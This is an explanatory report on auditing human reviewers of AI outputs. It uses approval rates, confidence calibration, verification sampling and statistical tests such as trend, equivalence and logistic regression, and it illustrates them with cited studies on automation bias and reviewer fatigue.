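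Training a model to estimate its own accuracy may not make its confidence scores reliable. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to do this. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, so an error that a model repeats consistently would receive a high score. An organisation should therefore check calibration on its own cases, and again when the model or the type of case changes.

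If the confidence score doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones, the auditor needs another indicator of difficulty. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 67% of the time on those that needed five. Sorting its answers by the number of look-ups would give an auditor a range of difficulty that its stated confidence does not. In Ahuja's tests, an auditor could have used the type of task. The models made no errors when copying fixed details from a document, but were wrong about 20% of the time when checking whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions. The indicator cannot come from the reviewers' own behaviour, because if an auditor defined difficult cases as those that reviewers often override, those cases would have lower approval by definition.

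The auditor also needs to know whether reviewers saw the score. Fang and colleagues report that doctors are more likely to use an AI system's output when it comes with clear confidence information, so displaying a score can change approval rates, as can displaying a warning. Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied a system that hid predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a notice that it was abstaining. Hiding these predictions prevented some of the loss of accuracy that wrong predictions cause, but clinicians who saw the notice missed more conditions and undertreated patients.

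### How outputs reach the reviewer

An organisation may send people only the outputs the AI is unsure of and release the rest automatically. The automatic releases are not approvals, so the log covers only the low end of the approval curve. Suppose outputs scoring above 80% skip review, and accuracy among the others runs from 60% to 75%. The careful reviewer's approval rate would rise by less than 10 points across that range, compared with nearly 23 points between 60% and 95% accuracy, and the smaller rise is much harder to distinguish from chance. A system that withholds its least certain predictions, like the one in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, removes the low end instead.

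The remedy for automatic release is to send a random share of the high-confidence outputs to review as well. If 9,000 of 10,000 monthly outputs score above the threshold, a 3% share adds 270 reviews. At 95% accuracy, 13 or 14 of those outputs would contain errors. The added outputs should enter the ordinary queue without a label, so that reviewers treat them like any other output. Software should select them, since a supervisor is likely to choose interesting cases. To estimate the approval rate across all outputs, the auditor counts each of the 270 as about 33 outputs, the number above the threshold that it represents.

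The random share also shows whether the threshold is working. Yorke simulated a rule that sent any output scoring below 0.99 to a person. In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and the unflagged ones matched the human coding 84% of the time, against 70% for all outputs, so the rule was finding many of the errors. When the model was prompted to reason step by step first, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged outputs were barely more accurate than the full set. One possible reason is that the software took the probability from a point before the model's final answer. Without a sample from above the threshold, an organisation that changed its prompt could lose nearly all of its human review and notice only a shorter queue.

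Testing a threshold before deployment reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Ahuja chose thresholds on half of the cases, aiming to let through errors in no more than 1% of outputs, and then applied them to the other half. Among set-ups in which the model cited its sources and stated its confidence, 3 out of 20 exceeded the 1% limit.

### Checking approvals as well as overrides

Overrides attract attention because each is a disagreement that someone may have to settle. If the organisation obtains reference answers only for overrides, its estimates will have verification bias, which arises when the reviewer's decision determines whether anyone checks the output.

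Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 50 outputs, 40 of them wrong. An auditor who checks only the overrides will find 40 errors, all caught by the reviewer, and calculate a catch rate of 100%. The false rejection rate will also be 100%, because the only outputs known to be correct are the 10 that the reviewer rejected. The actual rates are 40% (40 of 100 wrong outputs) and about 1% (10 of 900 correct outputs).

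Now suppose the auditor also checks a random fifth of the 950 approvals and finds 12 errors among 190 outputs. That implies about 60 errors among all the approvals, so the reviewer caught 40 of about 100 errors, a catch rate of about 40%. Because 12 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 53%, but the auditor now knows that the reviewer is missing many errors. The same sample can supply the accuracy figures for the calibration table, as long as each checked approval counts five times and each override once.

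A small pilot can show where further checks would be most useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compared an AI model's labels for LinkedIn records with a blind reading of the same records. In the pilot, records the model had wrongly left unflagged accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the final result, so the next round of checks needed to concentrate on unflagged records. After a rule about location was added, wrongly flagged records mattered about as much as wrongly unflagged ones, so both flagged and unflagged records needed more checks.

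The people who provide reference answers should not know what the reviewer decided. Ideally, they should not see the AI's answer either, because automation bias can affect them too. When the output is a summary or a letter, they have to read it to judge it, so the auditor can instead mix approved and overridden outputs, show the AI's original version of each, and hide the confidence score.

The reference answers also need to be independent of the data that trained the AI. In the study by Baltay and colleagues, the AI had learned from the labels in a public collection of knee X-rays. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy appeared to rise from 60.4% to 65.3% when they used the AI. But if a label was wrong and the AI had learned the same mistake, a student who followed the AI was marked right. The researchers therefore asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade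 the images without seeing the labels, the AI's answers or the students' answers. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The panel is not a perfect standard either, as its members often disagreed before they conferred. But the study shows why checkers need the option of answering "indeterminate". The auditor should keep outputs marked this way in the data and calculate the results twice, once counting them as right and once as wrong. Dropping them makes the AI look better than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no answer had changed.

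Checkers make ordinary mistakes as well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect:

measured accuracy = ha + k(1 − a)

Measured accuracy is ah + (1 − a)k, where a is the AI's true accuracy, h is the share of right outputs that checkers mark as right, and k is the share of wrong outputs that they also mark as right. This has the same form as the approval formula because checkers, too, decide whether to accept an output. If h is 95% and k is 10%, true accuracies of 60% and 95% will appear as 61% and about 91%. The difference between confidence levels shrinks from 35 points to about 30, and the expected rise in approval shrinks with it. An auditor who knows h and k, perhaps from having a second group recheck some of the answers, can calculate true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − k)/(h − k).

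Automated checking can introduce errors. Sánchez's software marked some correct answers wrong because it did not treat "$8.4M" and "$8.4 million" as equal, so the accuracy figures in the calibration table are probably somewhat low. Ahuja found that the answer key put a client in the wrong regulatory category. As a result, two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared to be perfect because its answer contained the same error. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result looked implausible.

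### What to log for each decision

Baltay and colleagues' platform recorded the AI's answer, score and explanation, and each student's answer before and after seeing the AI's. Yorke recommends that organisations also document the model version, the settings, any excluded cases and the rule for sending outputs to review. An approval-rate audit needs at least the fields below. The software should save the score, the display and the route when the reviewer decides, because a later update may make them impossible to recover.

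| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Case | An identifier, the type of case and any other indicator of difficulty |
| AI output | The exact version the reviewer received, with the model version and settings |
| Confidence | The score and the method of calculating it |
| Display | Any score, colour band, explanation or warning that the reviewer saw |
| Route | The reason the output went to review, the threshold in force and, for a random selection, the chance of selection |
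| Reviewer | An identifier, with the times of opening the case and deciding |
| First read | The reviewer's own answer, if the system collects one before showing the AI's |
| Decision | Accepted unchanged, trivially edited, partly accepted, rejected or timed out, with a batch number for bulk approvals |
| Final version | What took effect, part by part |
| Reference answer | The answer or "indeterminate", who gave it, what they could see and the output's chance of selection for checking |

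## Testing whether approval varies with confidence

Suppose an organisation audits 1,000 decisions by a team of ten reviewers. It groups the outputs by confidence score, measures the AI's accuracy in each group and counts the approvals. The last column shows the approvals expected from a careful reviewer who, as in the earlier examples, catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs.

| Confidence | Outputs | AI accuracy | Approved | Approval rate | Expected from careful reviewers |
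|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 60% | 194 | 97.0% | 138 |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 293 | 97.7% | 246 |
| High | 500 | 95% | 490 | 98.0% | 459 |

The team overrode 23 outputs, while careful reviewers would have overridden about 157. Its approval curve looks flat, but the auditor still has to work out how much of that flatness could be due to chance and how many errors the team could have caught.

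### The rise from low to high confidence

Approval rises by one percentage point between low and high confidence, compared with nearly 23 points for careful reviewers. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one audit to another, is:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of outputs. The standard error is 1.36 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from about −1.7 to 3.7 points.

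This simple interval is unreliable when a proportion is close to 0 or 1, according to *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, and approval rates are often close to 1. A method devised by the statistician Robert Newcombe works better for such proportions. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* reports that Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly on small samples, and found this one more dependable than any of the simple ones. Here it gives an interval of −1.3 to 4.5 points, still far below 23.

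Under the approval formula, the rise in approval equals the rise in accuracy multiplied by s − f, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. Dividing the one-point rise in approval by the 35-point accuracy gap gives an s − f of about 0.03, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.10 (or up to 0.13 by Newcombe's method). The careful reviewer's s − f is 0.65. These intervals treat the 35 points as exact, although the auditor has probably estimated them from a sample. But even if the true gap were 25 points, a 4.5-point rise in approval would imply an s − f of only 0.18.

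A bigger worry is that the division assumes the same s and f at every confidence level. Political scientists face this problem when they use county totals to estimate how different racial groups voted, which is called ecological inference. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, start from the fact that a county's vote share is the average of its groups' vote shares, weighted by group size. The approval formula has the same form, with correct and wrong outputs as the two groups.

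In the 1968 US presidential election, for example, the segregationist George Wallace did best in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations, so a line through the county results would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported choosing Wallace. He did better in those counties because white voters there supported him more strongly.

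The audit's slope could mislead in a similar way. Suppose all 23 overrides were of wrong outputs. The team would then have caught 6 of 80 errors at low confidence, 7 of 60 at middle confidence and 10 of 25 at high confidence. The approval rates would be the same as those in the table, but s − f would range from 0.075 to 0.40, not 0.03.

### The most errors the team could have caught

Each override can catch at most one error, whether or not rates are constant. About 80 of the 200 low-confidence outputs are wrong and the team rejected only six, so it caught at most six of those errors, or about 7.5%. It may have caught none, because all six rejected outputs might have been correct.

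*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) traces this kind of limit to a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis and notes that it usually leaves a wide range. The range would run from zero to 77.5% for careful reviewers, and it is narrow for this team only because the team rejected so little. The calculation can therefore identify a review that catches almost nothing, but it can't show that a review with many overrides is good.

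The count of 80 errors may be an estimate. If the auditor has reference answers for a random 100 of the 200 outputs, and 40 of those outputs are wrong, the full group probably contains between 66 and 94 errors, which puts the maximum catch rate between 6.4% and 9.1%. If the auditor checked only 50 outputs and found 20 wrong, the group could contain as few as 56 errors, which raises the maximum to 10.7%. Checking more outputs would narrow the range without changing the conclusion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated this kind of partial checking on 8,000 exam questions, grouping the AI's answers by confidence and repeating the sampling 5,000 times across five checking budgets.

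These limits apply only to these 200 outputs. The team's catch rate on future outputs is less certain, because a team that catches 15% of errors in the long run could, with bad luck, catch only 6 of 80, though even 15% is far below 70%.

Across all three levels, the team caught at most 23 of about 165 errors, or 14%. The low-confidence group gives a tighter limit because it contains nearly half of the errors but only six of the overrides.

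### Using every level

Comparing only high and low confidence ignores the 300 decisions in the middle. The Cochran–Armitage test for trend uses all three groups. It asks whether approval rises or falls steadily across ordered levels, as medical researchers might ask whether recovery becomes more common at higher doses. The auditor gives each level a number, x. Plain 1, 2 and 3 would do, but the measured accuracies 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 are better, because the slope is then another estimate of s − f. The test statistic is:

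z = Σr(x − x̄) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × Σn(x − x̄)²]

In this formula, r is the number of approvals at each level, n is the number of outputs at that level, x̄ is the average accuracy across all 1,000 outputs, and p is the overall approval rate. The team's slope is 0.028, with a z of 0.79. If approval were unrelated to accuracy, a slope at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 43% of the time. For careful reviewers, z would be about 7.6, which would almost never occur by chance.

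The test can mislead when it combines results from reviewers who handle different mixes of low- and high-confidence outputs. Suppose one reviewer approves 99% of outputs at every confidence level and handles 20 low-confidence outputs and 400 high-confidence ones. A colleague approves 85% at every level and handles 180 low-confidence outputs and 100 high-confidence ones. Together they approve 86% of low-confidence outputs and 96% of high-confidence ones. The combined approval rate rises by ten points with confidence, although neither reviewer's rate changes.

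Logistic regression deals with this by comparing like with like. It models the odds of approval, meaning the approval rate divided by the override rate:

log(odds of approval) = b × accuracy + a term for the reviewer + a term for the case type

The reviewer term accounts for each person's general leniency, and the case-type term accounts for differences between types of case, such as small refunds and disputed claims. The coefficient b then shows whether the same reviewer approves more often when accuracy is higher within the same type of case. The auditor should also measure accuracy within each case type. If low-confidence claims are no less accurate than high-confidence ones once disputed claims are separated out, there is no reason for b to be positive.

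The regression also has to account for repeated decisions by the same person, because 100 decisions by one reviewer are weaker evidence about the team than one decision each from 100 reviewers. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did this in a model of whether people approved an AI agent's requests to go beyond its task. The model also included terms for the type of action and the order in which people saw the requests. With only ten reviewers, clustered standard errors are rough, so the auditor should also look at each reviewer's figures.

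Regression coefficients are hard to interpret directly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own first answer on a five-point scale, and each extra point multiplied their odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. The raw percentages are much clearer, with adoption falling from 81.8% among the least confident answers to 35.9% among the most confident. An auditor should convert the coefficient b into predicted approval rates at each confidence level before reporting it.

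If a reviewer approves everything, a regression can't produce a finite estimate of their leniency, because their decisions don't vary. Statisticians call this separation. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *Habituation at the Gate* when they fitted a separate regression to each of 400 people who reviewed code written by AI. They had to exclude 57 reviewers, of whom 52 had never approved anything and five had always approved. That was reasonable in a study of change, but in an audit for rubber-stamping it would remove the people the audit is meant to find. Firth's method, which *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod* describes, adjusts the regression so that it always gives a finite estimate. The auditor can also list the reviewers who approved everything, with the number of low-confidence outputs each one approved.

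### Showing that a curve is flat

The trend test found no significant slope, but that doesn't establish that the curve is flat. A test on too few decisions will usually find no significant slope even if approval does vary with confidence. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call mistaking "no significant difference" for "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

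If the organisation had audited only 20 low-confidence and 50 high-confidence outputs, and the team had approved 19 and 49 of them, the approval rate would have risen with confidence from 95% to 98%. That three-point rise would not be significant, but its 90% interval, by Newcombe's method, would run from about −5 to 18 points. Reviewers with a useful ability to spot errors could have produced that result.

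Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that approval changes meaningfully with confidence unless the data contradict this. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest change in approval that would still be too small to matter. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, the standard procedure that *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. One test assumes that approval truly rises by at least the margin, and the other that it falls by at least that much. If the data contradict both assumptions, the auditor can conclude that any change is smaller than the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

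The full audit passes with a margin of five points. Its 90% interval by Newcombe's method runs from −1.0 to 3.8 points, so the auditor can report that approval barely varies with confidence. With a margin of three points, the result would be inconclusive.

The choice of margin therefore needs a justification. A team that caught 19% of errors and rejected 5% of correct outputs would show a rise of roughly five points, and an organisation that relies on review to stop mistakes could reasonably treat anything weaker as no protection. Tomek and colleagues accept that people will choose different margins, but want them to state and justify their choice. Organisations should also set the margin before they know the results. In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO asks them to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable tolerances in a test plan, and they should record the margin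 there too.

In a very large audit, a rise in approval can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the team had made 100,000 decisions at the same approval rates, the one-point rise would be statistically significant but still well inside the five-point margin. A manager could truthfully report only that approval "rises significantly with confidence", even though the review misses nearly every error. Even a large rise may not come from careful review, because a reviewer who looked only at the score and rejected low-scoring outputs would also produce one.

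### How many decisions an audit needs

The number of decisions depends mostly on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives a formula for comparing two proportions:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of decisions at each level and p̄ is the average of the two approval rates. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For approval rates of 98% and 92%, the formula gives 206 decisions at each level.

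The next table also shows how long a single reviewer who sees ten low-confidence cases a month would take to reach each total.

| Approval at high and low confidence | Implied s − f | Decisions per level | Time at ten low-confidence cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 69% (careful reviewer) | 0.65 | 47 | 5 months |
| 98% and 92% | 0.17 | 206 | 21 months |
| 98% and 95% | 0.09 | about 590 | 5 years |
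| 98% and 97% | 0.03 | about 3,830 | 32 years |

An audit of one person can identify a careful reviewer within half a year, but it can't measure slight differences in care, because the model, the caseload and the reviewer would probably all change over the 21 months needed. Using more high-confidence decisions, which are usually plentiful, reduces the number of low-confidence decisions needed, but only up to a point.

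An equivalence test can show that approval rates at two confidence levels differ by less than five percentage points. If reviewers approve 97.5% of outputs at both levels, the test needs about 170 decisions per level for 80% power.

Short audits of individuals are especially risky if reviewers fail whenever their approval rate doesn't rise significantly with confidence. In a month with ten low-confidence and 25 high-confidence cases, roughly 70% of careful reviewers would fail.

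One way to judge a run of approvals is to calculate how likely a careful reviewer would be to produce it. A careful reviewer approves 69% of low-confidence outputs, so the chance of approving ten in a row is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%. For 20 in a row, it is about 0.06%. A run of 20 is therefore strong evidence that the reviewer is not meeting that standard of care, although a reviewer who approves 92% of low-confidence outputs would approve 20 in a row about one time in five.

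### Looking at individual reviewers

The 1,000-decision audit measures the team as a whole, so its 97% approval rate for low-confidence outputs may not match any individual reviewer's rate. If each of the ten reviewers handled 20 low-confidence outputs, all six rejections might have come from one person. That reviewer would have approved 70% of their low-confidence outputs, almost exactly the rate expected from careful review, while the other nine approved all of theirs.

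Reviewers in the same group can accept AI output at very different rates. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, two radiologists accepted 68% and 66% of the AI's suggestions and the third accepted 41%, for an overall rate of 59%. Overrides can also vary in quality. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those decisions were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so removing every judge's power to override would have prevented the best judges from correcting the algorithm.

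Separate figures for each reviewer bring back the problem of small samples, and ranking the reviewers makes it worse. If 20 equally careful reviewers each saw ten low-confidence outputs in a month, the strictest would typically approve about four and the most lenient nine or ten. A ranking would make this chance variation look like a large difference in diligence, and the order would change the next month.

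Published death rates for British surgeons show how easily a small sample can miss poor performance. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated that a typical caseload of 55 bowel-cancer operations gave only about a 20% chance of identifying a surgeon whose patients died at three times the national rate. Reaching 90% would take more than 200 operations. They concluded that a result within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. Likewise, an unremarkable approval curve from a few dozen decisions is not reliable evidence that a reviewer is performing acceptably.

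A report reflects uncertainty more honestly if it sorts reviewers into three groups, as *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* proposes for doctors who read mammograms. A doctor is rated adequate if their whole confidence interval meets the standard, inadequate if the whole interval falls short, and uncertain otherwise. An uncertain rating calls for more data or another kind of review. Most reviewers with ten low-confidence cases a month would start out as uncertain.

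Another approach, shrinkage, pulls each reviewer's approval rate towards the group average, more strongly when the reviewer has fewer cases. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, on sepsis care in German hospitals, notes that rates adjusted this way predict future performance better. Suppose a team approves 80% of low-confidence outputs on average, and the auditor gives that average the weight of 30 cases. A reviewer who approves ten out of ten gets an adjusted rate of 85%, and one who approves 90 out of 90 gets 95%. Shrinkage helps auditors avoid hasty accusations but is less useful for clearing reviewers, since it also makes a rubber-stamper with few cases look ordinary.

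Testing many reviewers produces false alarms even when each test is sound. If an organisation has 40 careful reviewers and flags anyone who approves ten low-confidence outputs in a row in a month, it should expect to flag about one of them every month. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of reviewers, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For 40 reviewers the threshold becomes 0.125%, which 20 straight approvals would meet but ten would not. Splitting the results further by case type or week adds more tests, so the auditor should decide in advance which comparison counts and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

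### Change over time

An average over several months can also hide a reviewer who became less careful over time. Yu and colleagues found such a shift among their 400 code reviewers, who reviewed changes proposed by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in each person's first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

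Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But they had no direct measure of whether the AI's code improved. If it did, good reviewers should also have approved more and commented less.

An approval-rate audit can distinguish a more accurate AI from a less careful reviewer if it measures the AI's accuracy in each period. Suppose a reviewer initially rejects 70% of incorrect outputs and 5% of correct ones, and their approval of low-confidence outputs then rises from 69% to 82%. If the AI's accuracy on those outputs has risen from 60% to 80%, that improvement explains the whole increase. If accuracy is still 60% and the reviewer still rejects 5% of correct outputs, the share of incorrect outputs they reject has fallen to about 38%.

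Attention can fade much faster than this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, this pattern was visible only in the combined results. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, and testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who saw the command sooner. Still, the drop is large enough to justify logging each decision's position in the session and adding it to the regression.

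To catch such changes early, Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look. The auditor should count these runs only among low-confidence outputs, because long runs are normal where the AI is nearly always right. Even then, a careful reviewer with 120 low-confidence cases a year will probably have at least one run of ten approvals by chance.

Harrison and colleagues favour continuously monitoring a running total of observed minus expected approvals. For low-confidence outputs, each approval adds 0.31 to the total and each override subtracts 0.69, so a careful reviewer's total fluctuates around zero. A reviewer who approves 97% gains about 0.28 per decision and reaches 14 after 50 decisions, more than four times the typical chance variation at that point. Checking continuously causes more false alarms, so the organisation should set the alarm level by working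 out how often a careful reviewer would trigger it.

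## Why the approval pattern can mislead in both directions

A reviewer can produce a healthy-looking approval curve by reading only the confidence scores. In the 1,000-decision audit, 80 of the 200 low-confidence outputs are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 62 of the 200, catching 56 errors and rejecting 6 correct outputs. A colleague who never opens the cases could reject 62 at random because the scores are low, and would have the same 69% approval rate for low-confidence outputs. But about 40% of a random selection will be wrong, so the colleague would catch only about 25 errors and reject about 37 correct outputs.

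The score-following reviewer can match the careful one at the other levels too:

| Confidence | Approved by both | Careful: errors caught | Careful: correct outputs rejected | Score-following: errors caught | Score-following: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 56 of 80 | 6 of 120 | about 25 of 80 | about 37 of 120 |
| Middle | 82% | 42 of 60 | 12 of 240 | about 11 of 60 | about 43 of 240 |
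| High | 92% | about 18 of 25 | about 24 of 475 | about 2 of 25 | about 39 of 475 |

Both curves rise by nearly 23 points, so dividing by the accuracy gap gives a slope of 0.65 for both reviewers. For the careful reviewer, this is the true difference between the catch rate and the false rejection rate. For the score-following reviewer, the true difference is zero at each confidence level, because both rates are 31% at low confidence and about 8% at high confidence. The slope misleads because both rates fall as confidence rises. Over the whole queue, the careful reviewer catches about 116 of the 165 errors and the score-following reviewer about 38.

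Reviewers can reasonably use the score to decide which outputs to examine longer. But if the score determines their verdict, their judgment isn't independent, because it can't differ from the score.

### Why the overall catch rate is not enough

An auditor can use reference answers to distinguish the two reviewers, but only by comparing how often each rejects right and wrong outputs at the same confidence level. Across the whole queue, a reviewer can get excellent figures by relying on the confidence score alone.

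Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, show that an approval pattern can look excellent even when reviewers have only the AI's confidence score to go on. They had 200 people watch one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, participants saw which colour an AI system had judged most numerous and how confident it was, then decided whether it was right. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so watching the animation could not help. By the last ten of 50 rounds, people who saw ordinary confidence scores accepted 90% of the AI's right answers and 18% of its wrong ones. Their catch rate was therefore 82% and their false rejection rate 10%, a larger difference than the careful reviewer's.

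The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones more cleanly than real scores usually do. Someone using them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Participants also learned after every round whether they had been right, which few reviewers do. Even so, the result means that a good overall catch rate does not rule out score-following.

Wide confidence levels can hide the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the 200 low-confidence outputs consist of 100 that are right half the time and 100, with somewhat higher scores, that are right 70% of the time. A reviewer who picks all 62 rejections at random from the lower-scoring half will reject about 31 errors and 31 correct outputs. Across all 200 outputs, that is 39% of the errors and 26% of the correct outputs, which looks like a slight ability to tell right from wrong. An auditor should therefore compare outputs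 with nearly equal scores, or include the exact score in the regression.

It is unclear how often people follow the AI's confidence score in practice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether its advice was correct. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The quality of its explanation mattered more. An auditor has to test for either pattern rather than assume it.

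### Two medical studies that are easy to misread

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, use an AI system that was about 81% accurate to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. When the system displayed a confidence below 90%, the clinicians agreed with it less than when it displayed no score (β = −0.186, or about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale). They also took longer to make the diagnosis. The paper reports no significant change in performance with low confidence, even though both changes look like signs of care.

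The design makes it hard to say what caused the lower agreement. Everyone worked alone first, then saw suggestions without scores, and later saw scores, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the difference. The researchers also did not assign confidence to images at random, and images on which an AI system has low confidence are probably harder for clinicians too. Agreement was a rating, so a small drop in the average does not show how many suggestions the clinicians would have rejected. They gave their own diagnosis only when their rating fell below 3.

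The performance result is also doubtful. The paper gives a coefficient of −0.087 (p = 0.675) for low confidence and −0.015 (p = 0.020) for high confidence. These figures imply standard errors that differ by a factor of about 30, whereas the standard errors for trust, agreement and time are nearly the same at both confidence levels. Swapping the two p-values makes the standard errors for performance nearly the same too, so the p-values seem likely to have been transposed. In that case, performance was significantly worse with low confidence, by about nine percentage points. The clinicians' caution did not come with better diagnoses on either reading. Comparing their agreement with right and wrong suggestions at the same confidence would have been more informative.

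*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), the second study, reports a far steeper pattern, with override rates of 99.3% for diagnoses with 70–79% confidence, 48.1% for those with 80–89%, and 1.7% for those with 90–99%. No clinician reviewed the cases. The researchers had a language model, Qwen 2.5, produce diagnoses from 6,689 old hospital records and used a formula to decide which ones to "override". Because the paper describes the rates as evidence of clinician acceptance, a reader could easily mistake them for the decisions of very discerning doctors.

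The formula adds weighted scores for the model's stated confidence, the similarity of its diagnosis to the one in the record, and the length of its text. If the total falls below a threshold, the diagnosis counts as overridden. The weights and the threshold depend on how clear the model rated its reasoning. With a "moderate" rating, confidence has a weight of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.65. A diagnosis with the maximum confidence score gets 0.60 for confidence and at least 0.07 for length, so it passes even if similarity adds nothing. One with the minimum confidence score gets at most 0.40 from confidence and length combined, so it needs a very close match with the recorded diagnosis to pass.

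Overrides fall as confidence rises because confidence helps determine whether an override occurs. The overall override rate also fell, from 87.64% to 33.29%, because Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues adjusted the formula. Neither result measures human judgment, and they leave the comparison with physicians' own overrides to future studies.

Company logs can mislead in the same way. If software rejects every output below a certain score and records each rejection as an override, the approval curve will slope even if the reviewers approve everything that reaches them. The auditor should find out who or what made each decision before calculating any rate.

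### Flat curves with an innocent explanation

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time at every confidence level. Out of every 100 outputs, the careful reviewer approves 85.5 of the 90 correct ones and 3 of the 10 incorrect ones, for an approval rate of 88.5%. The curve is flat because this rate is the same at every confidence level, even though the reviewer catches 70% of errors.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, found confidence scores almost as uninformative. They had three language models answer 2,000 questions that patients might ask about their radiology reports, and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The correlation between confidence and quality never exceeded 0.124. GPT-4o mini's answers were inadequate about 16% of the time, both overall and when its confidence was 8 or more. The two rates could hardly have differed,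 because 84% of its scores were exactly 9, leaving very few low-confidence answers for comparison.

An auditor would have done better to compare approval rates by type of question. The models accurately answered 98% of questions about terminology, but only 82% of those about how certain a diagnosis was. The careful reviewer's approval rate should differ by about ten points between those two types, so little or no difference would be a reason for concern.

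The three models in that study are old, and some later ones do better. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions across 20 specialties. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of about six percentage points. But the gap varied by specialty. Averaged over all six models, it was about 4 points for skin conditions and 14 for social and preventive medicine, so a hospital could have usable confidence scores in one department and poor ones in another.

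On some tasks, some recent models' confidence scores are higher when they are wrong than when they are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging authors' ages from their writing, and this was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Claude Fable 5's confidence was only weakly correlated with whether it was right (0.119). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible reason for such results. Across the models it tested, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by an answer or withhold it much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

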